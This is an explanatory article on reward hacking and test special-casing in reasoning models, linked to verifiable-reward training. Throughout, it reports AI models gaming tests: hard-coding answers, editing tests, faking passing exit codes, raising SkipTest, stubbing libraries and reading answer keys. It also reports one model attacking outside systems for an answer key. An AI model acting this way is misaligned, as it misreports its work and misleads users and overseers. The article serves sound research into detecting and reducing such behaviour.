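# Test special-casing in reasoning models and its link to verifiable-reward training

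## What test special-casing is and how models are trained on test results

Test special-casing is a way of passing software tests without solving the problem they are meant to check. The code handles the particular inputs a test uses and gives wrong answers, or none, on other inputs. Human programmers do this, usually as a stopgap, and in 2024 and 2025 developers and outside testers found AI models doing it too, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Some models also edited the tests, or stopped the test program before it could report a failure.

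By then, developers had begun to train language models by reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The models had also become much better at programming. Either change could have caused the behaviour, and distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how tests work and how training uses their results to change a model.

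### Tests, harnesses and exit codes

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. For a function that adds two numbers, a test might supply 2 and 3 and check that the result is 5. Large projects have thousands of unit tests, so programmers use another program, called a test harness, to run them and collect the results.

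When a program ends, it returns a whole number, called the exit code, to the program that started it. By convention, zero means success and any other number means a problem. The documentation page *Exit codes* lists seven codes for pytest, a test harness for Python. Code 0 means that pytest found tests and all of them passed, code 1 means that some failed, and code 5 means that it found no tests. A system that scores thousands of programs automatically may check only the exit code, not the full printout that a person could read.

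In practice, tests cover only a sample of a program's possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass them all. Such a program is a false positive.

### One function, four ways to pass

Suppose the task is to write a function called `is_prime`, which takes a whole number and returns "true" if it is prime (greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself) and "false" otherwise. Three tests check that it returns "true" for 2 and 7 and "false" for 9.

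An honest solution tries every smaller number as a divisor:

```
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The expression `n % d` gives the remainder of n divided by d, so the function returns `false` as soon as it finds a number that divides n evenly. It is correct for every n but slow when n is large.

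A hard-coded solution passes the same tests in one line:

```
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 7)
```

This version returns "true" for 2 and 7 and "false" for everything else, including 11 and 13. Hard-coding is the simplest form of special-casing because the code returns the expected test values directly.

Test tampering means changing a test instead of fixing the function. For example, if the function returns "true" for every number, it fails the third test, which expects "false" for 9. The model can make it pass by editing that test to expect "true".

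The exit-code trick lets code pass its tests without a working function. The submitted code ends the test program with exit code 0 before the first comparison, and a harness that checks only the exit code records a pass.

A careless solution can also pass. A function that checks only whether 2 or 3 divides a larger number passes all three tests but calls 25 prime. This false positive involves no trick, yet the exit code alone cannot distinguish it from the hard-coded version. The usual remedy is to hold out some tests. Held-out tests on 11 and 25 would expose both functions, though they would not show which was hard-coded and which was careless. They would not expose the early exit if the harness still checked only the exit code.

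### The same hacks on larger tasks

All of this is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) is set up much like the prime-number example. The model works in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases and a script that runs the tests. It may view, edit and run any of them, so it can hard-code the answers, submit a solution that reads the answers from the test file, or edit the testing files. The benchmark holds back 30 per cent of the original test cases, up to ten, and the model is not told.

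Held-out test results are harder to interpret for larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks that range from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Its visible tests exercise each feature alone, its held-out tests combine the features, and it measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. Leading models passed nearly all the visible tests, and smaller models showed larger gaps. However, a model that builds each feature properly but can't make them work together would also show a gap, so the measure mixes cheating with lack of skill.

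*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided that ambiguity by using tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so any pass shows a hack and the share of attempts that pass is the hack rate. In its opening illustration, the task is to write an ordinary `is_prime` function, but the altered test requires the function to return false for 7. A correct function therefore fails, and one that passes must contain something like a line that returns false when the number is 7.

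Their transcripts contained four kinds of hack. Models changed the tests despite instructions not to, or special-cased them. They also returned objects that redefined equality so that any comparison with the expected answer came out true, and wrote functions that counted the tests' calls so they could give different answers to the same input. Two models with the same hack rate may use quite different methods. On one set of impossible tasks, built from real software projects, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by changing tests, in more than 79 per cent of their hacks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 per cent of the time.

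Some shortcuts don't involve the tests or the answers in them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed one of its own models' attempts at repair tasks from real projects and found that the model sometimes searched for the fix that human developers had already published. The resulting code may be perfectly correct, but the problem is how the model obtained it, which no test of the finished code can detect.

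### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, which comes largely from the internet and includes a great deal of program code. Each prediction error leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by the same method from prepared examples of requests and good responses.

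The next stage uses people's preferences. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning differs from the earlier stages in that the model produces its own attempts, which the training system scores, instead of learning to copy example answers.

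Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the predicted preference with a program that checks the outcome. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly published family of models, introduced it under that name as a final stage after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. That run was small, with about 10,000 prompts, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

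The change also alters what information training uses. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning needs worked examples that include the reasoning, typically written by human experts, while RLVR needs only questions and their answers. RLVR rewards a response only if it is verifiably correct. The text the model writes before its answer doesn't affect the reward, apart from a penalty if the model drifts too far from how it was at the start of the stage.

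Commercial models follow a less tidy sequence. The same book describes many repeated rounds of training for leading models and notes that their developers have not published full details. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, released with the model, mentions pretraining by word prediction, human feedback, reinforcement learning guided by written principles, and further reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. People outside these companies cannot look up how much of the training rewarded passing tests, so much of the later argument has to proceed without that information.

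### One training step on a coding task

The Qwen Team builds coding tasks from bug fixes that developers have merged into public software projects. It separates each fix from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its broken state, and packs everything into a sealed container with a script that returns "pass" or "fail". Before using the task, it checks that the script returns "fail" for the broken project and "pass" for the repaired one. This shows that the tests can detect the bug, but not that every program that passes has fixed it.

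In a training step, the model receives a description of the bug and access to the project, then makes several separate attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because a language model picks each fragment of text partly at random. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the general pattern for RLVR, in which a checker scores each of several candidate solutions to one problem. On a coding task, the checker is the harness, which runs the tests on every attempt. An attempt that passes receives a reward. The training system then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely.

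Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Five fail, two repair the bug and one special-cases the tests. The last three earn the same reward, and the adjustment strengthens whatever produced each of them. If none of the eight had contained a working hack, the adjustment would have had no hack to strengthen. Whether training reinforces special-casing therefore depends on both the reward and what the model was already able and inclined to try.

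Attempted hacks also don't always succeed. In the Qwen Team's review of attempts on training tasks, 8 per cent involved tampering with the harness, and only 41 per cent of those passed, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution were rarer, at 4 per cent, and 72 per cent of them passed. The team had already closed several known loopholes, which may explain the low pass rate for tampering. The model may also have tampered mostly on hard tasks, where any approach would have done poorly, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

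### Hacking in training and hacking after release

During training, a successful hack changes the model. The Qwen Team plotted one such run. The share of attempts that passed the tests, which drove the training, could stay high while the share that passed without a detected shortcut fell sharply late in the run.

After release, a model receives no reward for passing tests. If a user asks for a bug fix and the model hard-codes the expected values, the tests pass but the model's parameters don't change. People also call this reward hacking, which is a little misleading because there is no reward. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4.1, accordingly defines the term by the task, as finding a loophole that satisfies the letter of a request but not its full spirit.

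A model's behaviour after release is still evidence about its behaviour in training, because tendencies learned in training persist and a user's project with failing tests looks much like a training task. Anthropic directly links the two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stating that the model's special-casing emerged from reward hacking during reinforcement learning and that automated classifiers found the pattern in training transcripts. For most models, outsiders can observe only the behaviour of the finished product.

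The Anthropic addendum allows a rough comparison between hack rates in two of the company's training environments and hack rates on coding requests with no legitimate solution, where a model can only hack or admit that it can't solve the problem. Anthropic tested these requests both with minimal instructions and with an explicit instruction not to hack.

| Model | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Unsolvable tasks, minimal instructions | Unsolvable tasks, told not to hack |
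|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 2% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 2% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10% | 3% | 52% | 18% |

Sonnet 3.7 has the highest rate in every column, as one would expect if habits from training carry over. For the three newer models, rates in training match behavior elsewhere less closely. Opus 4.1 hacked less than Opus 4 in the first training environment, but Anthropic judged it somewhat more likely to hack in actual use because it did slightly worse on some of the other tests. All three newer models had low rates in both training environments but still hacked about half of the unsolvable tasks without instructions not to. The table covers only four models from one company, so it can illustrate the link but gives little indication of how strong it is.

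A model may also special-case tests because it learned hard-coding from human code in pretraining, or because it is taking the request literally. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 one set of impossible tasks under four different wordings. It cheated more than 85 per cent of the time with the two loosest, one of which told it to pass all the tests. It cheated 1 per cent of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a hack rate measured after release reflects both the model and its instructions.

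A model that behaves well after release may still have learned to hack in training. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack, and in simulated tests it attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. Yet it appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader. OpenAI calls behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what a model takes its grader to reward, whether the grader is part of training, a test or everyday use. A reward-seeking model could hack heavily in training and show little of it to an ordinary user.

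### New reward or new abilities?

Test hacking may have spread because training began to reward it, which is the training-signal explanation. The capability explanation is that models became able to find and carry out hacks, and would have done so under other kinds of training as well.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports special-casing outside programming. Models had to find a general rule in puzzles, for example that trains carrying red cars go east. Some instead listed the right answer for each train, which satisfied the checker without giving a rule. This shortcut appeared in models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in models without that training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The pattern suggests that RLVR causes special-casing but doesn't establish it, because GPT-5 is also newer and more capable than GPT-4o. The shortcut also became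 more common as the puzzles grew harder and as models spent more computation on their answers.

The two explanations may not be fully separate. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, which would mean that a model's ability partly determines how much hacking it learns from the reward. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after RLVR, or the same training with different tests, because only one of the two factors changes in each comparison.

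## Why test-based rewards could produce cheating, and what rival explanations predict

Some developers adopted program-checked rewards partly to avoid reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek wrote that it did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they are open to hacking in large-scale training. It instead used fixed rules, such as checking whether code passes a set of test cases. But tests also have gaps that a model can exploit, and how strongly training reinforces such a hack depends on how the other attempts at the same task scored.

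### The group-relative advantage

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that is now common in RLVR. The numbers below illustrate a mechanism and may not describe how o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained.

GRPO compares the model's attempts at one task, called a group, and gives each a number called its advantage. A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The formula is:

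```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a share p of the attempts pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the resulting advantages, which are √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

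DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts. If 15 fail and the only pass is a hack, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The hack's advantage is then (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9.

Now suppose that eight honest attempts also pass. Nine of the 16 attempts earn a reward, so the mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.496. The hack's advantage falls to (1 − 0.5625)/0.496, or about 0.9. The hack earns the same reward in both groups, but training reinforces it more than four times as strongly in the first.

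Each row of this table describes a group of 16 with exactly one successful hack:

| Honest passes | Failures | Hack's advantage | Each failure's advantage | Hack's advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | −1.13 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column is for a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised the division because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Without the division, a hack that is the only pass is still reinforced about twice as strongly as a hack among eight honest passes, so the bias towards hacks on hard tasks shrinks but remains.

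These figures describe single attempts. For a whole group, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Other things being equal, the group with eight honest passes and one hack changes the model about twice as much as the group with the lone hack. However, eight-ninths of its reinforcement goes to honest solutions, while in the other group all of it goes to the hack. The proof also implies that once all 16 attempts at a task pass by hacking, training on that task neither strengthens the hack nor removes it.

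On average, GRPO reinforces a hack that passes more often than the other attempts at the same task, even if the hack often fails. The harness tampering in the Qwen Team's review, for example, worked about 40 per cent of the time. GRPO would discourage such a hack on a task where the other attempts pass 60 per cent of the time, but would strongly reinforce it on a task where they pass 5 per cent of the time. Failed hacks would do little to offset that reinforcement, because failures carry only a small penalty when most attempts fail.

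### When honest passes are scarce

Results from small training runs fit this account. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The model could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. On a hard set, where the model initially solved 20 per cent of the problems, every run without a safeguard ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49 per cent, the share of runs that ended in hacking was 60 per cent, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

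Easy and hard problems may differ in other ways, so it helps to keep the problems the same and vary how much reward comes from honest solutions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) did this with two small models by limiting how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. With lower limits, from 50 down to 10, both models started rewriting the tests sooner.

Greater ability can reduce hacking as well as increase it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes training on an arithmetic puzzle that gave 0.1 points for correct formatting and up to 0.9 more for a correct answer. Models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters often settled on the formatting points first, but a model with 7 billion did not. According to the paper, training doesn't push a model to settle for the formatting points if it can solve more than about one puzzle in ten from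 the start. Similarly, a model that is better at programming can carry out more hacks, but there are fewer tasks it can pass only by hacking.

### Where the first hack comes from

How often a group of attempts contains a hack to reinforce depends on the model. If a model produces a working hack in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6 per cent, so about 159 of 10,000 groups would have a hack to reinforce. If the rate is 1 in a million, the expected number of hacks in all 160,000 attempts is 0.16, and most such runs would contain none, even though the tests are equally easy to exploit. A more capable model can therefore be more likely to produce a first hack, and rewarding that hack can make it more frequent.

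Longer training also gives a rare hack more chances to appear. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 made without supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. If every question had been a coding task open to the same one-in-a-million hack, it would have appeared about five times.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a training run at OpenAI in which general hacks, including the exit-code trick, quickly spread to nearly every training environment. They also propose the capability explanation, citing anecdotal evidence that agents found more complex hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. But more reinforcement learning makes agents more capable and also gives them more reward for hacking, so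 this observation fits both the capability and the reward explanations.

The first hack can also come from imitation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models an arithmetic puzzle and a test file they could rewrite. Only two learned to hack under RLVR alone. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting RLVR. About 1.2 per cent of those solutions were cheats, and that was enough for most of the larger models to learn to hack once RLVR began. One larger model, with 8 billion parameters, still did not.

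EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized a tendency to hack to new coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. A simple version of the training-signal explanation, in which any exploitable test soon produces a hacking model, is therefore wrong. The model's starting tendencies matter, and these are distinct from its ability.

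### Predictions of the two main explanations

The training-signal and capability explanations both predict that models trained heavily with RLVR will hack more than their predecessors, because RLVR changes the reward and improves the model at the same time. Their predictions differ for two equally capable models when only one has gone through RLVR with exploitable tests. The training-signal explanation predicts that the RLVR-trained model will hack more, while the capability explanation predicts no difference.

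Such pairs are rare. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and pretraining but may differ in any part of their later training. A cleaner comparison would put two copies of one model through RLVR, one with sound tests and the other with exploitable tests. Both copies would get better at programming, but only the one with exploitable tests would be rewarded for hacking.

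The training-signal and capability explanations also predict different effects from repairing the reward. If the training signal explains hacking, a model trained with repaired tests should hack less even on other tasks where hacks still work. If capability explains it, the model should hack those tasks as often as before, because it is just as able to. In the OpenAI run, hacking fell sharply after engineers patched the bugs behind it, but patched hacks no longer earn reward, so the fall is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a more informative design, which measured hacking on separate impossible tasks after either ordinary coding practice or practice that rewarded hacks.

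Task difficulty is less useful for distinguishing the explanations. In the logic puzzles of Helff and colleagues, models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Models would show this pattern if they had learned a habit of hacking on training tasks they rarely passed honestly, but also if they were capable and hacked only when they couldn't find the answer.

The explanations differ more in their predictions about which tasks models will hack and how. If training rewards are responsible, hacking should be most common on tasks that resemble the training tasks, and models should favour the methods that worked there. A model trained with a harness that checked only exit codes might fake a passing exit code even where hard-coding the expected outputs would be easier. If capability is responsible, models should hack wherever they can manage the hack but not the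 task, including in kinds of work that no program scored during training. As models improve, their hacks should become more elaborate, and hacking should fade on any task they learn to solve.

The capability explanation also needs a reason why a model would use a hack it can carry out. One possible reason is that the model takes a request to make the tests pass literally. If so, a clear instruction not to hack should stop most of the hacking, whereas a habit learned in training should be more likely to persist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked unsolvable tasks about as often with such an instruction as without it. That looks like a habit, although a model that was poor at following instructions could produce the same result.

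### Access, attention and published examples

Three other changes could have increased the number of reported hacks.

The first difference is in the tools. A chat model that returns code in a single reply can't edit the test file or see which tests failed. A coding agent can often do both, and it can try again after each failure. Repeated tries alone make special-casing more likely to occur in a session. If a model special-cases in 2 per cent of its tries, and the tries are independent, it will do so at least once in about 18 per cent of ten-try sessions. Error messages may also reveal the expected values, which makes hard-coding easier.

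If access is the main cause, older models should hack about as much as newer ones when given the same tools, and fixing the training reward should have little effect. The kind of hack should also depend on the agent's permissions, with test tampering only where the agent can write to the tests or the harness. Thaman found that restricting file access cut the exploit rate by about 37 per cent, but such restrictions should reduce hacking whatever its cause. Giving the same access to a capable model that had never been through RLVR would be more informative.

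Models may always have special-cased tests, and testers may only have begun to look for it. If so, older models should hack about as often as newer ones on today's tests, and saved transcripts from earlier years should contain hacks that nobody noticed. Neither a model's training reward nor its ability should make much difference to its hack rate. Thaman's comparison comes close to testing this because it includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside o3. A low rate in the older models would count against this explanation, but it wouldn't show whether they lacked the ability to hack or the training that rewards it. Even if hacking did become more common, closer attention could explain part of a rise in reports.

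The remaining possibility is that later models learned reward hacking from their pretraining data, which may include research papers, news stories and developers' complaints about earlier models, along with code that those models wrote. If so, models with more recent pretraining data should hack more, even if their later training is the same. Removing these documents should reduce hacking, and the hacks should resemble published ones. This explanation does not easily account for the first models that developers caught hacking, although researchers had described reward hacking in games and simulations long before.

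*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sets up a small version of this situation. It trains open models on synthetic documents about how the test environment works, then gives them clean instruction training and 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming problems. Reading about a loophole could make a model hack often enough for the reward to reinforce hacking, for example by raising the chance of a hack from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

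### Selection and learning

Training could lead to more hacking in two ways. It could increase the frequency of an error or hack that the model already produced (selection), or it could teach the model an exploit that it did not produce before (learning). Under selection, the hack came from pretraining or fine-tuning and the reward only changed its frequency, so both main explanations would be partly right. The reward would play a larger role under learning.

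In Mroueh's mathematical analysis of an idealised version of GRPO, training multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a question by the same factor. Suppose that a model solves a problem honestly in 1 of 1,000 attempts and hacks it in 9 of 1,000. If training raises the pass rate to nearly 100 per cent, about 90 per cent of attempts will be hacks, because the nine-to-one ratio stays the same. In this example, selection alone makes a rare hack the model's usual response, without the model learning a new exploit.

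In real training, all questions share the same parameters, so training on one task can change what the model does on others. The exit-code trick can work on thousands of tasks and be reinforced by each of them, while an honest solution mostly helps with similar problems. The share of hacks can therefore grow, and a hack can appear on tasks where the model had never used it. Whether that counts as selection or learning depends partly on how the terms are defined.

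The most direct check is to sample the model many times before training, on the same tasks and with the same tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with three small models and a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang identified 11 recurring errors that the tests wrongly accepted during training. Nine of them made up at least as large a share of the false positives before training as during it. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded attempts that were false positives stayed flat in two models and fell in the third.

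This is good evidence of selection, but only for a mild kind of failure. The wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, more like the careless prime-number function than the hard-coded one. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and little chance to develop anything elaborate in 400 steps.

Evidence for learning is harder to get. If 1,000 samples from the starting model contain no hacks, its true hack rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, and nearly 5 per cent of groups of 16 samples would then contain at least one. A rising hack rate doesn't distinguish learning from selection, since both can produce it. Stronger evidence would be an exploit that changes during training into a form the starting model doesn't produce even in a very large sample.

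Wu and Tang describe a possible case of models learning a new hack during training. From the first training step, their models often rewrote the tests but left real checks in place, which their own solutions failed. The models mostly went back to honest attempts for about 15 steps, then rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. The same sequence appeared in five repeated runs with each model, and Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase helped the models find the better hack. But the starting models may already have produced the print-only version on rare occasions. GRPO would then have made the failed version rarer and the working one more common, without the models having to learn a new hack. A large enough sample from the starting models could show whether they already produced the print-only version.

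## First reports from developers and outside testers, 2024 to 2025

Outsiders cannot sample a commercial model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the first public evidence about models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was descriptive. Developers reported what they had noticed during training, and outside testers reported what they found in transcripts of nearly finished models. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, published such accounts between September 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave different explanations for what they saw.

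### An early case on a broken task

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024 for the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, describes a hack in a security evaluation rather than in unit tests. The evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In one attempt, a bug in OpenAI's set-up had kept the target system from starting. While scanning the network for the target, o1-preview found that a misconfiguration had exposed the controls of the machine hosting the challenges. It briefly tried to work out why the target had failed, then started a modified copy of the target that printed the flag.

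OpenAI called this benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. It also wrote that o1-preview's reasoning skills had contributed to more reward hacking than it saw with GPT-4o, on tasks that were vaguely specified or impossible because of bugs. This is a form of the capability explanation, but OpenAI gave no hack rates for either model, and o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in its reinforcement learning as well as its skill.

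Hacks are also hard to count in security contests, because the goal is to break into systems and an unforeseen shortcut is arguably a good answer. On the professional-level challenges, most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. One challenge, for example, was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough.

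OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) reports that the company no longer observed reward hacking on its security tasks with the finished o1. The finished model was no better at these tasks than o1-preview and solved fewer of the college-level challenges, 13 per cent against 25 per cent. OpenAI may have stopped seeing reward hacking because the models differ, or because it had repaired the broken challenge.

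### Two hacks that spread through a training run

In OpenAI's next report, Baker and colleagues followed an unnamed reasoning model during training. It belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Its coding tasks involved adding features to existing projects, and it received a reward if the unit tests passed.

Two hacks worked on nearly all of these tasks. The first was the exit-code trick, which a bug in the environment made possible. In one attempt, the model wrote in its reasoning that the required component would be hard to implement in full. It then considered exiting early and added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass." The tests passed, and the attempt earned a high reward.

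The second hack used SkipTest, a signal in Python's test tools that skips a test, such as one that makes sense only on another operating system. Programmers normally put this signal in the test, but the model put it in the code being tested, so any test that called the code stopped and counted as skipped. In the prime-number example, `is_prime` would send the signal instead of returning an answer. A harness that looks only for failures would find none, because the test would stop before checking an answer.

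The plot of the run shows each hack as a tall spike that rises quickly and falls sharply once OpenAI's staff had patched the bug that made the hack possible.

OpenAI has not published its training algorithm, but the group-relative formula shows how a patch could work so fast. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts at a task use the hack and two solve the task honestly. Before the patch, all 16 pass, so the task has no effect on the model. After the patch, the 14 hacks fail, which gives each honest attempt an advantage of √(14/2), or about 2.6, and each hack an advantage of about −0.4. If all 16 attempts had used the hack, they would all fail after the patch and the task would again have no effect, so the model would have to unlearn the hack on other tasks.

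The hack's quick spread to nearly every environment is strong evidence that rewards can make a hack common once a model has found it. Reinforcement easily explains the speed, since each task with the same bug rewards the same trick. A jump in programming ability is an unlikely cause, because that ability usually improves gradually during training. Reinforcement doesn't explain why the model first tried to exit early.

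### Hacks that fitted a single task

Smaller spikes in the same run often came from hacks that exploited a weakness in a single task. OpenAI barred the model from editing the tests and the testing framework, which it could edit in a separate experiment, but some tests relied on other code that the model could change. In one attempt, pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, produced an error. The model replaced the library with a stub, a stand-in with just enough code for the tests, and deleted or stubbed 19 other files until every test passed.

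When the tests checked little, the model could pass them with much less work. One task involved a genetic algorithm, which scores candidate solutions for fitness and builds new candidates from the best ones. The tests expected a fitness of zero, so the model gave every candidate zero. In another task, the tests covered only one function, so the model made a verification step always return "true".

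The model also wrote a program that opened the test file while running, extracted the expected value and returned it. Baker and colleagues were not sure why the model had chosen this elaborate form of hard-coding. On another task, OpenAI had accidentally left a compiled copy of the reference solution among the files, and the model converted it back into readable code and copied it.

Some of these hacks, such as the pandas stub, took considerable skill. This fits the view, repeated in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (10 March 2025), that more capable models find more complex hacks. But the early exit, one of the two hacks that spread furthest, needs only a line or so of code, which an older model could probably have written. For the simple hacks, the reward seems to have mattered more than programming skill, although noticing the bug may itself have taken some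 ability.

In another attempt, the model first tried to write a correct solution and failed repeatedly. It then wrote code that passed the tests by returning the error codes they expected. Anthropic had described the same sequence in Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month earlier.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's explanation

In the section "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests" of its February 2025 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally special-cased tests when working as a coding agent, for example in the company's programming tool Claude Code. Most often the model returned the expected test values directly, but it also sometimes changed the tests to match its code's output.

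The model typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging after each failure. Special-casing usually came after repeated failures, particularly when the tests conflicted or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general solution. The model often labelled the special case in a comment. Programmers label stopgaps the same way, so the comments may be a habit from pretraining. They also suggest that the model was not trying to hide the shortcut.

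A reward that depends only on the final test run would encourage a model to try an honest solution first and add a special case if that fails. When the special case passes, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the switch from one approach to the other. A model that always gave up after honest failures would receive less reward.

Anthropic's statement that the special-casing emerged from reward hacking during reinforcement learning is the most direct support either developer gave in this period for the training-signal explanation. It carries some weight because Anthropic could read the training transcripts, but the company published no supporting data. The card does not give the rate of special-casing at the start and end of reinforcement learning, or compare the model with a version trained on different rewards. The presence of hacks in the training transcripts does not show that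 training made the model hack more.

Anthropic's account of its repairs is the closest thing to an experiment. It reported that changes to training before release significantly reduced special-casing in typical use, though it called its measures partial. If so, training can at least make the behaviour rarer. Anthropic did not describe the changes, however, so it is unclear whether the improvement supports the training-signal explanation. It would if Anthropic repaired exploitable tests, but a penalty for special-casing could have worked whatever the original cause.

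The company also advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions, which it had found could reduce special-casing further. An instruction not to hack didn't help on the unsolvable tasks, but asking for a general solution can only help when the model can find one.

User testing did not reveal the problem because it was infrequent in normal use. Anthropic also used classifiers to check the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking. The behaviour seems to need long coding sessions with failing tests, which resemble training tasks more than ordinary conversations do. The training-signal explanation predicts this pattern, but special-casing would be rare in ordinary conversations anyway, because most contain no tests.

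### How often o3 hacked METR's tasks

Neither developer's account gave a hack rate for a finished model. METR's tests of o3 did give rates, although some are for an earlier version of the model. METR published an evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025 and one of o3 on 16 April. The same day, OpenAI (2025) released its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which includes a summary of METR's results. On 5 June, METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes many of the hacks in detail.

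METR used two collections of tasks. HCAST consists of software tasks, and its scores cannot exceed 1. RE-Bench consists of problems in AI research and engineering, such as making a program run faster, where an implausibly high score can reveal a hack. The results in this table count different things:

| Tasks | What METR counted | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| All HCAST tasks | Runs with reward hacking | 0.7% |
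| RE-Bench tasks | Runs with reward hacking | More than 43 times the HCAST rate |
| RE-Bench: speed up a graphics-chip operation | Runs that successfully tampered with the scoring | 5 of 24 |
| RE-Bench: speed up a fine-tuning script | Runs with reward hacking at some point | All |
| The same script, presented as real research | First responses that described a plan to hack | 14 of 20 |

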